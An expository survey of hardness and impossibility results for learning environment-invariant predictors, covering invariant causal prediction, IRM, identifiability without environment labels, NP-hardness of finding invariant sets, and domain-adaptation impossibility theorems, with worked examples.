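# Hardness results for learning predictors that stay stable across environments

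## Environments, invariant predictors and the kinds of hardness

Invariant learning is a branch of machine learning and statistics that uses data from several sources, such as different hospitals, cameras, or years of records, to build predictors that should keep working in a new source. Ordinary training pools all the data and keeps whatever patterns lower the average error, including those that hold only in the original sources. Invariant learning compares the sources and tries to keep only the relations that take the same form in all of them. Researchers have also proved theorems about the limits of invariant learning. Some concern what can be learned from the data at all, and others concern how long the search for a stable relation must take.

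The usual illustration is a classifier that tells cows from camels in photographs. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which 95% of the animals in one collection stand on their usual ground (cows on grass, camels on sand) and 70% do in another. A rule that looks only at the background is right 95% of the time in the first collection and 70% in the second, or 82.5% overall if the collections are equally large. On a farm where the cows stand on sand and the camels on grass, the same rule is always wrong, though body shape is as informative as before. Pooling the photographs hides the drop from 95% to 70%, which was a sign that the rule might fail elsewhere.

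Each collection is an environment, meaning a source of data with its own joint distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and label $Y$. Body shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in all environments. Background colour is a spurious feature because it helps to predict the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. An invariant predictor uses features for which the same prediction rule is optimal in every environment considered. Gu and colleagues also mention some irrelevant variables, such as the temperature when someone took the photograph. Including these makes the estimates slightly noisier but does not bias them.

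The usual target is low error in the worst environment. Write $R^e(f)$ for the average loss of predictor $f$ in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ for the training environments together with all the others that might arise. A good predictor is then one that keeps this number small:

$$\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}R^e(f).$$

This is a demanding target, and a predictor that meets it can do worse in ordinary conditions. If the background keeps matching the animal more than half the time, a classifier that ignores the background may lose accuracy. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) makes this trade-off precise for linear regression. The coefficients of the invariant relation minimise the worst-case squared error over all distributions of bounded variance that preserve that relation, but in any single environment a different linear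 rule may well have lower error.

### Why direct causes stay stable

Most of this literature explains invariance with a structural causal model, which writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise:

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}(X_i),U_i),\qquad Y := f_Y(\mathrm{PA}(Y),U_Y).$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}(Y)$, the "parents" of $Y$, are its direct causes, and the noise terms $U$ are independent of one another. No variable may cause itself through a loop. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, as when a farmer moves the camels or a hospital buys a new scanner. Each environment is the same model with some equations changed. The key assumption, called modularity, is that no environment changes the label's equation, so $f_Y$ and the distribution of $U_Y$ stay the same.

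The distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes is the same in every environment. When the causes take the value $x$, the label is $f_Y(x,U_Y)$, and $U_Y$ is independent of the causes and has the same distribution everywhere. An intervention can therefore make some values of $x$ much more common without changing how $Y$ is distributed at each of them. The distribution of $Y$ given one of its effects is less stable, because it depends on both how the effect arises and how often each value of $Y$ occurs, and environments can change either. Leaving out a direct cause can also break stability, because shifts in the missing cause then look like shifts in the noise.

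Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example small enough to work out by hand:

$$X_1\leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+N(0,1).$$

So $X_1$ causes the label and $X_2$ is an effect of it. There are two training environments, with $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone has coefficient 1 in both. A regression on $X_2$ alone has coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$, which is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. With both variables the coefficients are $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$, and these shift as well. (A regression on no variables at all is also invariant here. It always predicts zero.)

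Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the pooled data. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, ERM puts weight 0.0625 on $X_1$ and 0.9375 on $X_2$, and its mean squared error is 0.94. The invariant predictor $\hat Y=X_1$ is the one we should want, but its mean squared error on the same data is 15, sixteen times larger. If an intervention fixes $X_2$ at $10^6$, as in one of the new environments that Arjovsky and colleagues consider, the ERM predictor is off by more than 900,000, while the invariant predictor's error does not change. ERM fails here even though it correctly minimised its objective, because that objective does not account for differences between environments.

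### Testing subsets of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the stability of direct causes into a search method, invariant causal prediction. The user supplies $p$ observed variables and notes which environment each data point came from. For every subset $S$ of the variables, the procedure tests whether a single linear model of $Y$ on $X_S$, with a single noise distribution, fits all the environments. It reports only the variables common to all the subsets that pass:

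$$\hat S=\bigcap_{S\text{ not rejected}}S,\qquad P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

Here $S^*$ is the set of direct causes (or any other set for which the tested hypothesis is true), and $\alpha$ is the error rate of each test. To prove the guarantee, note that the test accepts $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When it does, $S^*$ is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection contains no variable outside $S^*$. Only this one test has to be correct, so no correction is needed for running $2^p$ tests. The proof also doesn't require knowing which variables the environments disturbed.

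The guarantee does not require the procedure to find every cause, so the procedure can satisfy it by reporting nothing. This happens in a four-variable example from Gu and colleagues. The label is $Y=2X_1+X_2+\text{noise}$, $X_3$ is an effect of $Y$ whose strength differs between two environments, and $X_4$ is unrelated to everything. Any subset that contains both causes and leaves out $X_3$ passes. The subset $\{X_1\}$ and the empty set also pass, because the environments do not disturb the causes and $Y$ has the same distribution in both. The intersection is therefore empty, even though $X_3$ can be identified as unstable from the data.

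Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes which sets of predictors give $Y$ a stable conditional distribution at the population level, where one knows each environment's distribution exactly, as if from infinite data. Suppose modularity holds and the environments vary enough that the conditional distribution of $Y$ changes for every set that contains a direct or indirect effect of $Y$ and every set that omits a direct cause. The stable sets are then exactly those that contain all the direct causes and none of the effects. There are usually many of these, and the smallest is the set of direct causes. In the four-variable example, the environments vary enough to rule out sets that contain the effect but not sets that omit a cause, so smaller sets are also stable.

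Patel's experiments also give some reason for caution about the $1-\alpha$, which assumes a valid test. In a kernel-based version of the method, two natural test designs wrongly rejected stable sets at rates of 0.493 and 1.000, against a nominal rate of 0.05.

"Invariant" has several strengths in this literature. Peters and colleagues require the whole distribution of the label given $X_S$ to stay the same. The computational theorems of Gu and colleagues use a weaker condition. Write $\Sigma_S^{(e)}$ for the matrix of second moments of the variables in $S$ in environment $e$, and $u_S^{(e)}$ for their products with the label, averaged. The best linear prediction from $S$ has coefficients

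$$\beta_S^{(e,S)}=\big(\Sigma_S^{(e)}\big)^{-1}u_S^{(e)},$$

and $S$ is an invariant set if these coefficients are the same in every training environment. The term has this linear meaning from here on.

### Learning a representation

Subset testing makes little sense for photographs, since no single pixel causes the label "cow". Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, learns the features instead of choosing among given ones. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction:

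$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all }e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

The constraint requires a single classifier on these features to be the best possible in each training environment. If the classifier can take any form and the loss is squared error or the usual classification loss, this means that the average label given the features must be the same in every environment wherever the environments overlap. This condition is weaker than the one Peters and colleagues test because it restricts only the mean. Without the constraint, the problem is ERM with equal weight on each environment.

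Each constraint contains a minimisation problem of its own, which makes the whole thing awkward to optimise. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Now $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier that stays at 1. The gradient measures how much scaling the prediction up or down a little would reduce the loss in an environment. If it is zero in every environment, changing the multiplier would not reduce the loss in any of them. For squared error the gradient is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X)(\Phi(X)-Y)]$, which is zero when the prediction is uncorrelated with its error. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and at $\lambda=0$ the method is ERM again.

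The earlier example shows the penalty at work. For a linear predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ the gradient is

$$2\big[\sigma^2(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2\big].$$

This can vanish at both $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$ only if $b=0$, and then $a$ must be 0 or 1. So the only predictors with zero penalty are $X_1$ and the constant zero, and $X_1$ has the lower loss. The ERM solution has gradients of about $+0.59$ and $-0.59$, which make a total penalty of $0.69\lambda$. But its summed loss is 1.9, against 30 for the invariant predictor $X_1$, so $\lambda$ has to exceed roughly 41 for $X_1$ to score better than the ERM solution under IRMv1. With a small $\lambda$, IRMv1 is close to ordinary training. The objective is also non-convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution even when $\lambda$ is large enough.

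The 2019 experiment that made IRM well known used handwritten digits in two colours. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that digit shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training environment, 90% of the other, and 10% of the test environment. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A model that saw the digits in greyscale reached 73.0% on the test, so IRM came fairly close to what was possible. However, the task was built for the purpose, and Patel's summary of later work is that gains over ERM often fail to reproduce. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the mixed record of invariant methods.

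### What can run short

An invariant method may fail in a new environment because the method is flawed, or because no method could have succeeded with what was available. Hardness theorems cover the second case, and what was missing differs from theorem to theorem.

One possibility is that even infinite data would not have helped. A quantity is identifiable if the population distributions of the training environments determine it uniquely. If two causal models produce the same distributions, no algorithm can tell them apart from the data. A theorem in *ZIN* (2022) shows that, when nobody recorded which environment each data point came from, any pooled distribution produced by one data-generating process can also be produced by another with different invariant features. In the coloured-digit setting, shape could be the stable feature and colour the spurious one, or the reverse, and the pooled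 data would look the same.

Even when the labels are available, the environments may be too few or too similar. Two random halves of one dataset count as a single environment here because they share a distribution. Zhou and colleagues argue that a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones. IRM can require a great many environments.

Another difficulty is the number of samples needed from each environment. Separating agreement rates of 95% and 70% by five standard errors takes about 100 photographs from each collection. If the rates were 95% and 94%, it would take about 26,000. Real problems involve comparing whole regressions instead of two percentages, but the difference between environments still has to be large relative to the estimation error, and in Patel's analysis the environment with the fewest samples determines that error. For linear models, Fan and colleagues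 constructed an estimator that needs about as much data as ordinary regression, provided the invariant relation is identifiable. However, their guarantee applies to the global minimum of an objective function, and the algorithm they use to find that minimum takes time exponential in the number of variables.

The remaining difficulty is computational, because 50 variables have about $10^{15}$ subsets to test. Peters and colleagues point out that if at most $s$ of the $p$ variables are direct causes, it is enough to test subsets of up to $s$ variables, which reduces the number of tests to the order of $p^s$. This is manageable when $s$ is 2 or 3 but infeasible when $s$ is 20. Complexity theory addresses whether a better algorithm could avoid the enumeration altogether.

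### P, NP and reductions

In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can solve. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a solution that can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding it takes longer. The standard example is 3SAT. Given a formula such as ($v_1$ or $v_2$ or not $v_3$) and (not $v_1$ or $v_3$ or $v_4$), usually with many more clauses, the problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables to true or false makes the whole formula true. Checking one setting takes a single pass through the formula, but $n$ variables allow $2^n$ settings. Similarly, checking whether a candidate set is invariant across two environments takes two regressions and a comparison of their coefficients, but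 the number of candidate sets doubles with each extra variable.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Any fast algorithm for B then yields a fast algorithm for A. To show that B is hard, one therefore translates a problem already known to be hard into B. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for even one NP-hard problem would make P equal to NP. Almost nobody expects that, but nobody has disproved it, so an NP-hardness result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP. Gu and colleagues proved that deciding whether two environments share an invariant set with non-zero coefficients is NP-hard.

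NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It rules out an efficient algorithm that is correct on every input, but an efficient algorithm may still work on nearly all the data that arise in practice. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) illustrates the difference with cliques, groups of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary network is NP-hard. In the planted clique problem, however, someone links $m$ points by coin flips and then hides a clique among them, and efficient algorithms can recover the clique if it is large enough.

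Average-case complexity concerns such random inputs, and an algorithm need only succeed on most of them. The seminar notes *Average-case complexity in statistical inference* (2025) argue for this standard on the ground that typical instances in many modern applications do not resemble the worst ones. Their main example of a computational-statistical gap is planted clique. Such a gap is a regime in which the data suffice for exhaustive search but, under a stated hardness assumption, not for any efficient algorithm. The usual conjecture is that cliques of size $m^{1/2-\delta}$, for any fixed $\delta>0$, lie in that regime.

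An average-case result is probably more relevant to practice, but its foundations are weaker. No one can currently derive the hardness of these statistical problems from P ≠ NP, so each result needs a further assumption, commonly the hardness of planted clique. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) cites a lower bound for detecting sparse principal components that rests on this assumption. Zhou and colleagues prove a gap of this kind for invariant learning, but they assume that a different problem is hard and state that they have not derived its hardness from planted clique.

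### Limits on one method and limits on all

Many results in this area show the limits of only a single method. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with sparse regression, which aims to predict from only a few of many variables. One natural objective penalises the number of variables used, and finding its exact minimum is NP-hard. This does not make sparse prediction itself hard, because the lasso, which penalises the total size of the coefficients instead, runs fast and predicts well under mild conditions. Similarly, a proof that the IRM penalty accepts a bad predictor does not apply to subset testing.

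Arjovsky and colleagues proved that $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently varied training environments are enough for linear IRM, where $d$ is the input dimension and $r$ is the rank of the representation. They did not prove that fewer would fail, so this guarantee is not a lower limit on the number needed. In their experiments, two or three environments were often enough.

A limit that applies to every method must come from the problem itself. The NP-hardness theorem of Gu and colleagues is such a limit. It applies to any algorithm that takes as input the matrices $\Sigma^{(e)}$ and vectors $u^{(e)}$ for two environments, whatever objective the algorithm uses. The theorem in *ZIN* is stronger in one respect, since it applies even to algorithms with unlimited computing time. Such a limit can depend heavily on the algorithm's input. In the coloured-digit example behind the *ZIN* theorem, IRM recovers the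 right feature once it has the environment labels.

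## When the training data cannot show which relation is stable

Proofs that no method can find the stable relation usually describe two possible worlds. Both produce the same training data, but any predictor that works in one fails in the other. An algorithm's output depends only on the training data, so it returns the same predictor in both worlds, and that predictor fails in at least one.

Randomised algorithms do not escape this. Let $D$ be the training data, $A(D)$ the predictor that the algorithm returns, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ the sets of predictors that perform acceptably in the two worlds. If no predictor belongs to both sets, then

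$$\Pr[A(D)\in C_1]+\Pr[A(D)\in C_2]\le 1,$$

because $D$ has the same distribution in both worlds. In at least one of them the algorithm therefore fails with probability 1/2 or more. Neither the sample size nor the running time appears in this argument, so more of either will not help. The ways out are to collect a kind of data that differs between the worlds, or to make an assumption that excludes one of them.

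A perfect regression in a single environment is no evidence that its coefficients are the stable ones. Suppose a linear rule puts weight on a variable outside the true set. Fan and colleagues prove that, as long as the variables may have large enough variance, some distribution consistent with the true coefficients makes this other rule the exact average of the label given all the inputs. Two environments are sometimes enough to identify the stable coefficients.

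### Two environments that agree on the wrong variable

Gu and colleagues give an example with two inputs, which they take from a family in the work of Fan and colleagues:

$$X_1\leftarrow\sqrt{0.5}\,\varepsilon_1,\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\sqrt{0.5}\,\varepsilon_0,\qquad X_2\leftarrow sY+\varepsilon_2.$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are independent standard normal variables, so $Y$ has variance 1. $X_1$ causes the label $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$ with strength $s$. Since $s$ is $1/2$ in one environment and 2 in the other, $X_2$ is a spurious feature.

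A regression of $Y$ on $X_2$ alone has coefficient $s/(s^2+1)$, which stays the same if we replace $s$ by $1/s$. The coefficient is $0.5/1.25=0.4$ in one environment and $2/5=0.4$ in the other. So $\{X_2\}$ is an invariant set by the linear definition, as is $\{X_1\}$, whose coefficient is 1 in both environments.

The regression on $X_2$ has mean squared error $1/(s^2+1)$, which is 0.8 when $s=1/2$ and 0.2 when $s=2$. The average is 0.5, the same as the error of $X_1$, so comparing the average errors of the invariant sets does not distinguish between them either. If three quarters of the data came from the environment with $s=2$, the average error of $0.4X_2$ would fall to 0.35, and choosing the set with the lower average error would select the effect $X_2$ over the cause $X_1$.

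The two rules come apart in a new environment. For general $s$ the rule $0.4X_2$ has error $1-0.8s+0.16(s^2+1)$, and at $s=-1$ this is 2.12.

| Predictor | Error at $s=1/2$ | Error at $s=2$ | Average in training | Error at $s=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $0.4X_2$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So far only one world is on the table, the one in which $X_1$ is the cause. The other reverses the arrows:

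$$X_2\leftarrow N(0,\,s^2+1),\qquad Y\leftarrow 0.4X_2+N\Big(0,\tfrac{1}{s^2+1}\Big),\qquad X_1\leftarrow\tfrac12Y+N\big(0,\tfrac14\big).$$

At $s=1/2$ and $s=2$ this model produces the same joint distributions as the original. In both models $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $Y$, and their variances and covariances with $Y$ are the same. But now $0.4X_2$ is the stable rule and $X_1$ is the effect. If a new environment flips the sign in the equation for $X_1$, the rule $\hat Y=X_1$ has an error of 2.5 (with the variance of $Y$ still at 1), while the error of $0.4X_2$ does not increase. An algorithm can have an error of 1 in both models by always predicting zero, but it cannot have an error of 0.5 in both.

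### Comparing the residual variances

The errors of 0.8 and 0.2 are enough to rule out $X_2$ if the noise in the stable relation has the same distribution in every environment, as Peters and colleagues assume. The residuals from $X_1$ have variance 0.5 in both environments, so $X_1$ passes this check and $X_2$ fails. The check works throughout this family of models. The residual variances $1/(s^2+1)$ are equal only if the two values of $s$ have the same absolute value, and the coefficients are then equal only if the signs also match, which would make the two environments identical.

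The full procedure of Peters and colleagues would still report no variables here, because the empty set passes too, as it did in the four-variable example. The variance check helps only a method that then chooses the most predictive passing set.

The equal-noise assumption can also be false. If one hospital measures the label less precisely than another, the residual variance differs even for the true direct causes, and the check rejects the correct set. Fan and colleagues assume only that the average of the label given its important variables stays the same. Under this assumption, the correct set passes despite uneven noise, but the reversed model, whose label noise drops from 0.8 to 0.2 between the environments, is no longer ruled out.

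### The identification condition

Under this weaker assumption, Fan and colleagues state a condition that rules out such ties. Let $\varepsilon^{(e)}$ be the noise in the stable relation, meaning the label minus its stable prediction, in environment $e$. Let $G$ be the set of variables whose correlation with that noise does not average out over the environments:

$$G=\Big\{j:\ \sum_{e}\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon^{(e)}X_j^{(e)}\big]\neq 0\Big\}.$$

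These are the variables that would bias a pooled regression, because they help to predict the noise. The condition is that for every set $S$ of variables,

$$S\cap G\neq\varnothing\ \Longrightarrow\ \beta^{(e,S)}\neq\beta^{(e',S)}\ \text{ for some environments } e,e'.$$

The condition requires that including any variable correlated with the noise makes the fitted coefficients differ between environments. Gu and colleagues use the same condition.

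The phrase "every set" matters because the condition fails in the example due to the set $\{X_2\}$ on its own. $X_2$ belongs to $G$, since its covariance with the noise is $s/2$, which averages 0.625. Adding $X_2$ to $X_1$ shifts the coefficients from about 0.89 and 0.22 in one environment to 0.33 and 0.33 in the other, so checking only what happens when a spurious variable joins the true cause would miss this failure.

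For two environments in this family with strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$, the condition holds when $s_1\neq s_2$ and $s_1s_2\neq 1$. The case $s_1=-s_2$ is a harmless exception, because the two biases cancel, $X_2$ drops out of $G$, and ordinary pooled regression already gives the right coefficients.

Fan and colleagues call the condition minimal for methods that use only linear information. Their argument again compares two possible worlds. If all the variables are jointly normal and the condition fails, some set that includes a variable outside the true set also predicts the label's average with the same coefficients in every environment, and the model gives no way to tell which set is the true one. Assumptions from outside the model, such as the equal-noise assumption above, can still distinguish them.

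The condition fails when there is an exact tie such as $s_1s_2=1$, but such a tie would be a coincidence. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, in structural causal models with interventions on the inputs, the condition holds unless the interventions are degenerate, and strengths drawn at random are degenerate with probability zero. Near-ties are more of a worry. With strengths of $1/2$ and 1.9, the two coefficients on $X_2$ are 0.400 and 0.412, and separating them by five standard errors takes about 116,000 samples from each environment.

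The data also cannot certify that the condition holds, because $G$ depends on the unknown true set. Gu and colleagues restate it without reference to the truth. An invariant set is a maximum invariant set if every other set of variables either leaves its pooled predictions unchanged when added to it, or fails to be invariant itself. In the example with strengths $1/2$ and 2 there is no such set, since $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_2\}$ are both invariant but their union is not. However, suppose that $s=1$ in both environments. All sets are then invariant, and the maximum invariant set is $\{X_1,X_2\}$, which contains the effect. Its prediction rule has an error of 0.33 in training and 1.22 at $s=-1$, where $X_1$ alone would still have 0.5. The maximum invariant set is thus the right answer only if the environments disturbed every variable that matters, and that is something one has to know or assume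 about how the data arose. (Gu and colleagues also show that finding an invariant set remains NP-hard when the condition holds.)

### When nobody recorded the environments

Everything above assumes that each data point is marked with its environment. Without this information the second world is much easier to construct, and *ZIN* gives an example with binary variables. Two features $X_1$ and $X_2$ each predict a label that is 0 or 1 equally often. In the pooled data, both features agree with the label in 63.75% of cases, only $X_1$ does in 11.25%, only $X_2$ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

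$X_1$ could be the stable feature, agreeing with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while $X_2$ agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The pooled agreement of $X_2$ is then 85%, and $0.75\times0.85=0.6375$, as required. But $X_2$ could equally be the stable feature, agreeing 85% of the time in both environments, while $X_1$ agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other, for an average of 75%. Both cases give the same four percentages. Splitting the data by environment would show which feature is stable, since only that feature would have a constant rate.

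*ZIN* (2022) illustrates this with two image tasks. In the usual coloured-digit task, shape is the stable feature. In the other, colour is stable and the label follows it in 85% of the images, while shape is unreliable. EIIL, which guesses the environments from the mistakes of an ordinary trained model, reached 67.2% test accuracy when shape was stable and 17.8% when colour was. Ordinary training showed the opposite pattern, with 14.5% and 80.1%. IRM, which had the true environment labels, reached 66.4% and 84.7%. EIIL therefore succeeds on the usual benchmark because it has a built-in bias that happens to suit that task.

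By the general theorem, every pooled distribution has a second possible origin of this kind. To prove it, write $X_v$ for the invariant features and $X_s$ for the spurious ones. For a single invariant feature, let the old spurious features be the new causes and draw the label from its distribution given them. To do this with an independent noise term, take $\eta_1$ uniform between 0 and 1 and set

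$$Y'=F^{-1}_{Y\mid X_s}(\eta_1),$$

where $F^{-1}$ is the inverse of the conditional distribution function. Then generate the old invariant feature from $Y'$ and $X_s$ in the same way, with a second uniform variable $\eta_2$. The result is

$$P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s)=P(X_v,X_s,Y),$$

which is just the original distribution, factored in a different order. With several invariant features, it is enough to move one of them to the spurious side.

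We can add environments to this construction by putting the points with $\eta_2<1/2$ in one environment and the rest in another. The label's relation to its new causes is the same in both environments, because $\eta_2$ is independent of those causes and of the label. The relation of $X_v$ to the label changes, unless $X_v$ is fully determined by the other variables. So the pooled data also fit a world with two genuinely different environments.

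The theorem allows the second world to be any causal model, but someone who knows in advance that the stable relation is, say, linear with noise of a known shape may be able to exclude the reversed model. *ZIN* argues that methods that work without environment labels must rely on a prior assumption like this, and that their designers should state it.

### Auxiliary information in place of labels

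Datasets often include auxiliary information $Z$, such as the time or place of a photograph. *ZIN* proposes using it to infer the environments. A function $\rho(Z)$ sorts the data into groups, and a penalty measures how much better a separate classifier for each group would do than a single shared one. Training chooses features that keep the total loss, including this penalty, small under the grouping that makes the penalty largest.

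Write $H(Y\mid\cdot)$ for the lowest average loss with which one can predict $Y$ from the given information. (For the usual classification loss this is the conditional entropy.) The method recovers the invariant features under two conditions on $Z$:

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho,$$

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for each spurious feature }X_s^k\text{ and some }\rho.$$

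The equality requires that no grouping based on $Z$ improve predictions made from the invariant features. The inequality requires that each spurious feature's relation to the label change under some grouping. Otherwise, the feature looks stable and the method keeps it.

The theorem also assumes that the method selects among features given separately, that the classifier is flexible enough, that every feature contributes information of its own, and that adding features cannot reduce the penalty for a spurious one to zero. The last assumption fails if the invariant features determine the label perfectly, because a group-specific classifier then cannot improve the prediction.

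*ZIN* proves that the two conditions are sufficient, and that they are necessary for its particular method. If either fails, some other choice of features scores better than the correct one. For the inequality, the proof also assumes that features which are separately stable are stable together. A different algorithm might use the same $Z$ differently.

The equality rules out some ways of grouping the data. If the grouping may depend on the label, it can put all the cows in one group and all the camels in another. Within each group no features are needed to predict the animal, so even body shape appears unstable. The same happens if the grouping can treat every data point separately, as it can in EIIL. $Z$ should therefore be neither a cause nor an effect of the label, and any path of influence between them should run through the invariant features. Judging whether this holds requires some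 causal knowledge, because the invariant features $X_v$ are what the method is meant to find.

The 2022 experiments varied the amount of auxiliary information available for detecting smiles in photographs of faces, where smiling was correlated with gender in the training data. With one annotation, such as whether the person looked young, accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. This increase is consistent with the inequality, because more annotations allow more groupings. IRM, which received gender itself, reached 75.0%.

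### Unlabelled data from the new environment

The new environment is another source of information. A hospital that wants to use a model may have many patient records of its own but no diagnoses for them. This setting is called domain adaptation.

In the two-variable example, unlabelled data would show that something had changed. At $s=-1$ the covariance between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is $-0.5$, whereas it was positive in both training environments. But the reversed model can produce the same unlabelled data, with

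$$X_2\leftarrow N(0,2),\qquad Y\leftarrow0.4X_2+N(0,0.5),\qquad X_1\leftarrow-0.625\,Y+N(0,0.18).$$

If $X_1$ is the cause, the rule $X_1$ has an error of 0.5 and the rule $0.4X_2$ has an error of 2.12. If $X_2$ is the cause, $0.4X_2$ has an error of 0.5 and $X_1$ has an error of about 2.3. One can tell from the unlabelled data that the relation between the inputs flipped, but not which of the two equations caused the flip.

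Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied which assumptions would make adaptation possible for a single training environment and a class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers. They considered three:

- Covariate shift: the distribution of the label given the complete input is the same in both environments, and only the frequencies of the inputs change.
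- Similar inputs: any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree with each other about equally often in the two environments.
- A good common classifier: some single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ has low error in both environments.

Covariate shift is a strong assumption. It fails in the two-variable example because changing $s$ alters how $Y$ depends on $X_1$ and $X_2$ together. Yet the theorems show that it is not enough, even combined with one of the other assumptions.

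Even when covariate shift holds and one classifier does well in both environments, learning can fail if the inputs are not similar. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) includes a theorem stating that there are input distributions such that, for every algorithm and every pair of sample sizes, some labelling satisfies both assumptions but leaves the algorithm with an error of at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/2. For example, suppose each classifier labels a number 1 if it lies below some threshold and 0 otherwise. All training inputs equal 0.2 and have label 1, and all new inputs equal 0.8. A threshold of 0.9 is perfect in both environments if the correct label at 0.8 is 1, and a threshold of 0.5 is perfect in both if the correct label is 0. The available data are the same in either case, so an algorithm cannot tell from them which threshold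 to choose.

Covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough if no single classifier does well in both environments. This theorem holds for any class that is small relative to the number of possible inputs, and the guarantee of failure has the same form. Redko and colleagues illustrate it with closely spaced points on a line that alternate between the training environment and the new one. Every label is 0 in training and 1 in the new environment. No point occurs in both, so covariate shift holds trivially. The two sets of inputs are almost indistinguishable to a threshold classifier, and each environment has a threshold that classifies it perfectly. But any threshold's error rates in the two environments add up to about 1, so the best classifier in training is wrong almost everywhere in the new environment.

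If the inputs are similar across environments and one classifier does well in both, ordinary training on the labelled data is enough, and the covariate shift assumption adds nothing. The standard bounds limit the error in the new environment to the sum of the training error, a measure of how much the inputs differ, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier achieves across the two environments. The difference in inputs can be estimated from unlabelled data, but estimating the lowest combined error usually requires some labels from the new environment, which are unavailable in this setting.

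Reweighting, a popular way to use unlabelled data, gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Ben David and colleagues prove that it can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even though the data available for the two tasks are indistinguishable. A set-up in the survey by Redko and colleagues shows how it can help. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and all the new inputs lie above 0.9. The best threshold in training is 0.7, which gets every new input wrong. Reweighting moves the threshold to 1, which gets every new input right. But if the labels above 0.9 had changed to 0 in the new environment, the available data would be the same, and reweighting would replace a threshold that gets every new input right with one that gets every new input wrong. Covariate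 shift rules out this second case, but unlabelled data cannot confirm that covariate shift holds.

Unlabelled data from the new environment sometimes show which of several predictors to choose when the training data cannot. Redko and colleagues report a 2012 theorem about linear classifiers, which split the space with a flat boundary. Two opposite points have label 1 and the point midway between them has label 0, so any linear classifier gets at least one of the three wrong. The new environment contains the midpoint and only one of the opposite points, in equal shares. Labelled training data cannot show which opposite point that is, so any classifier chosen without a sample from the new environment has an error of at least 1/2 in one of the two possible environments. A few unlabelled inputs are enough to show which opposite point is present.

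Even where adaptation is possible, it may need a great deal of data. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of samples required grows without bound as the number of possible inputs increases, even under very strong assumptions about how the two environments are related and when a small class is known to contain a perfect classifier for the new one. In some settings, though, most of these samples can be unlabelled ones from the new environment, and adaptation needs only as many labelled training examples as ordinary learning.

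## How many environments are needed, and how different they must be

With one cause and one effect, two environments are usually enough to tell the stable relation from the spurious one. An image has far more spurious features, mixed together in the pixels, so a learner can combine several unstable features into one that looks stable across the training environments. Each additional environment rules out some of these combinations, and the learner needs enough environments to rule out all of them.

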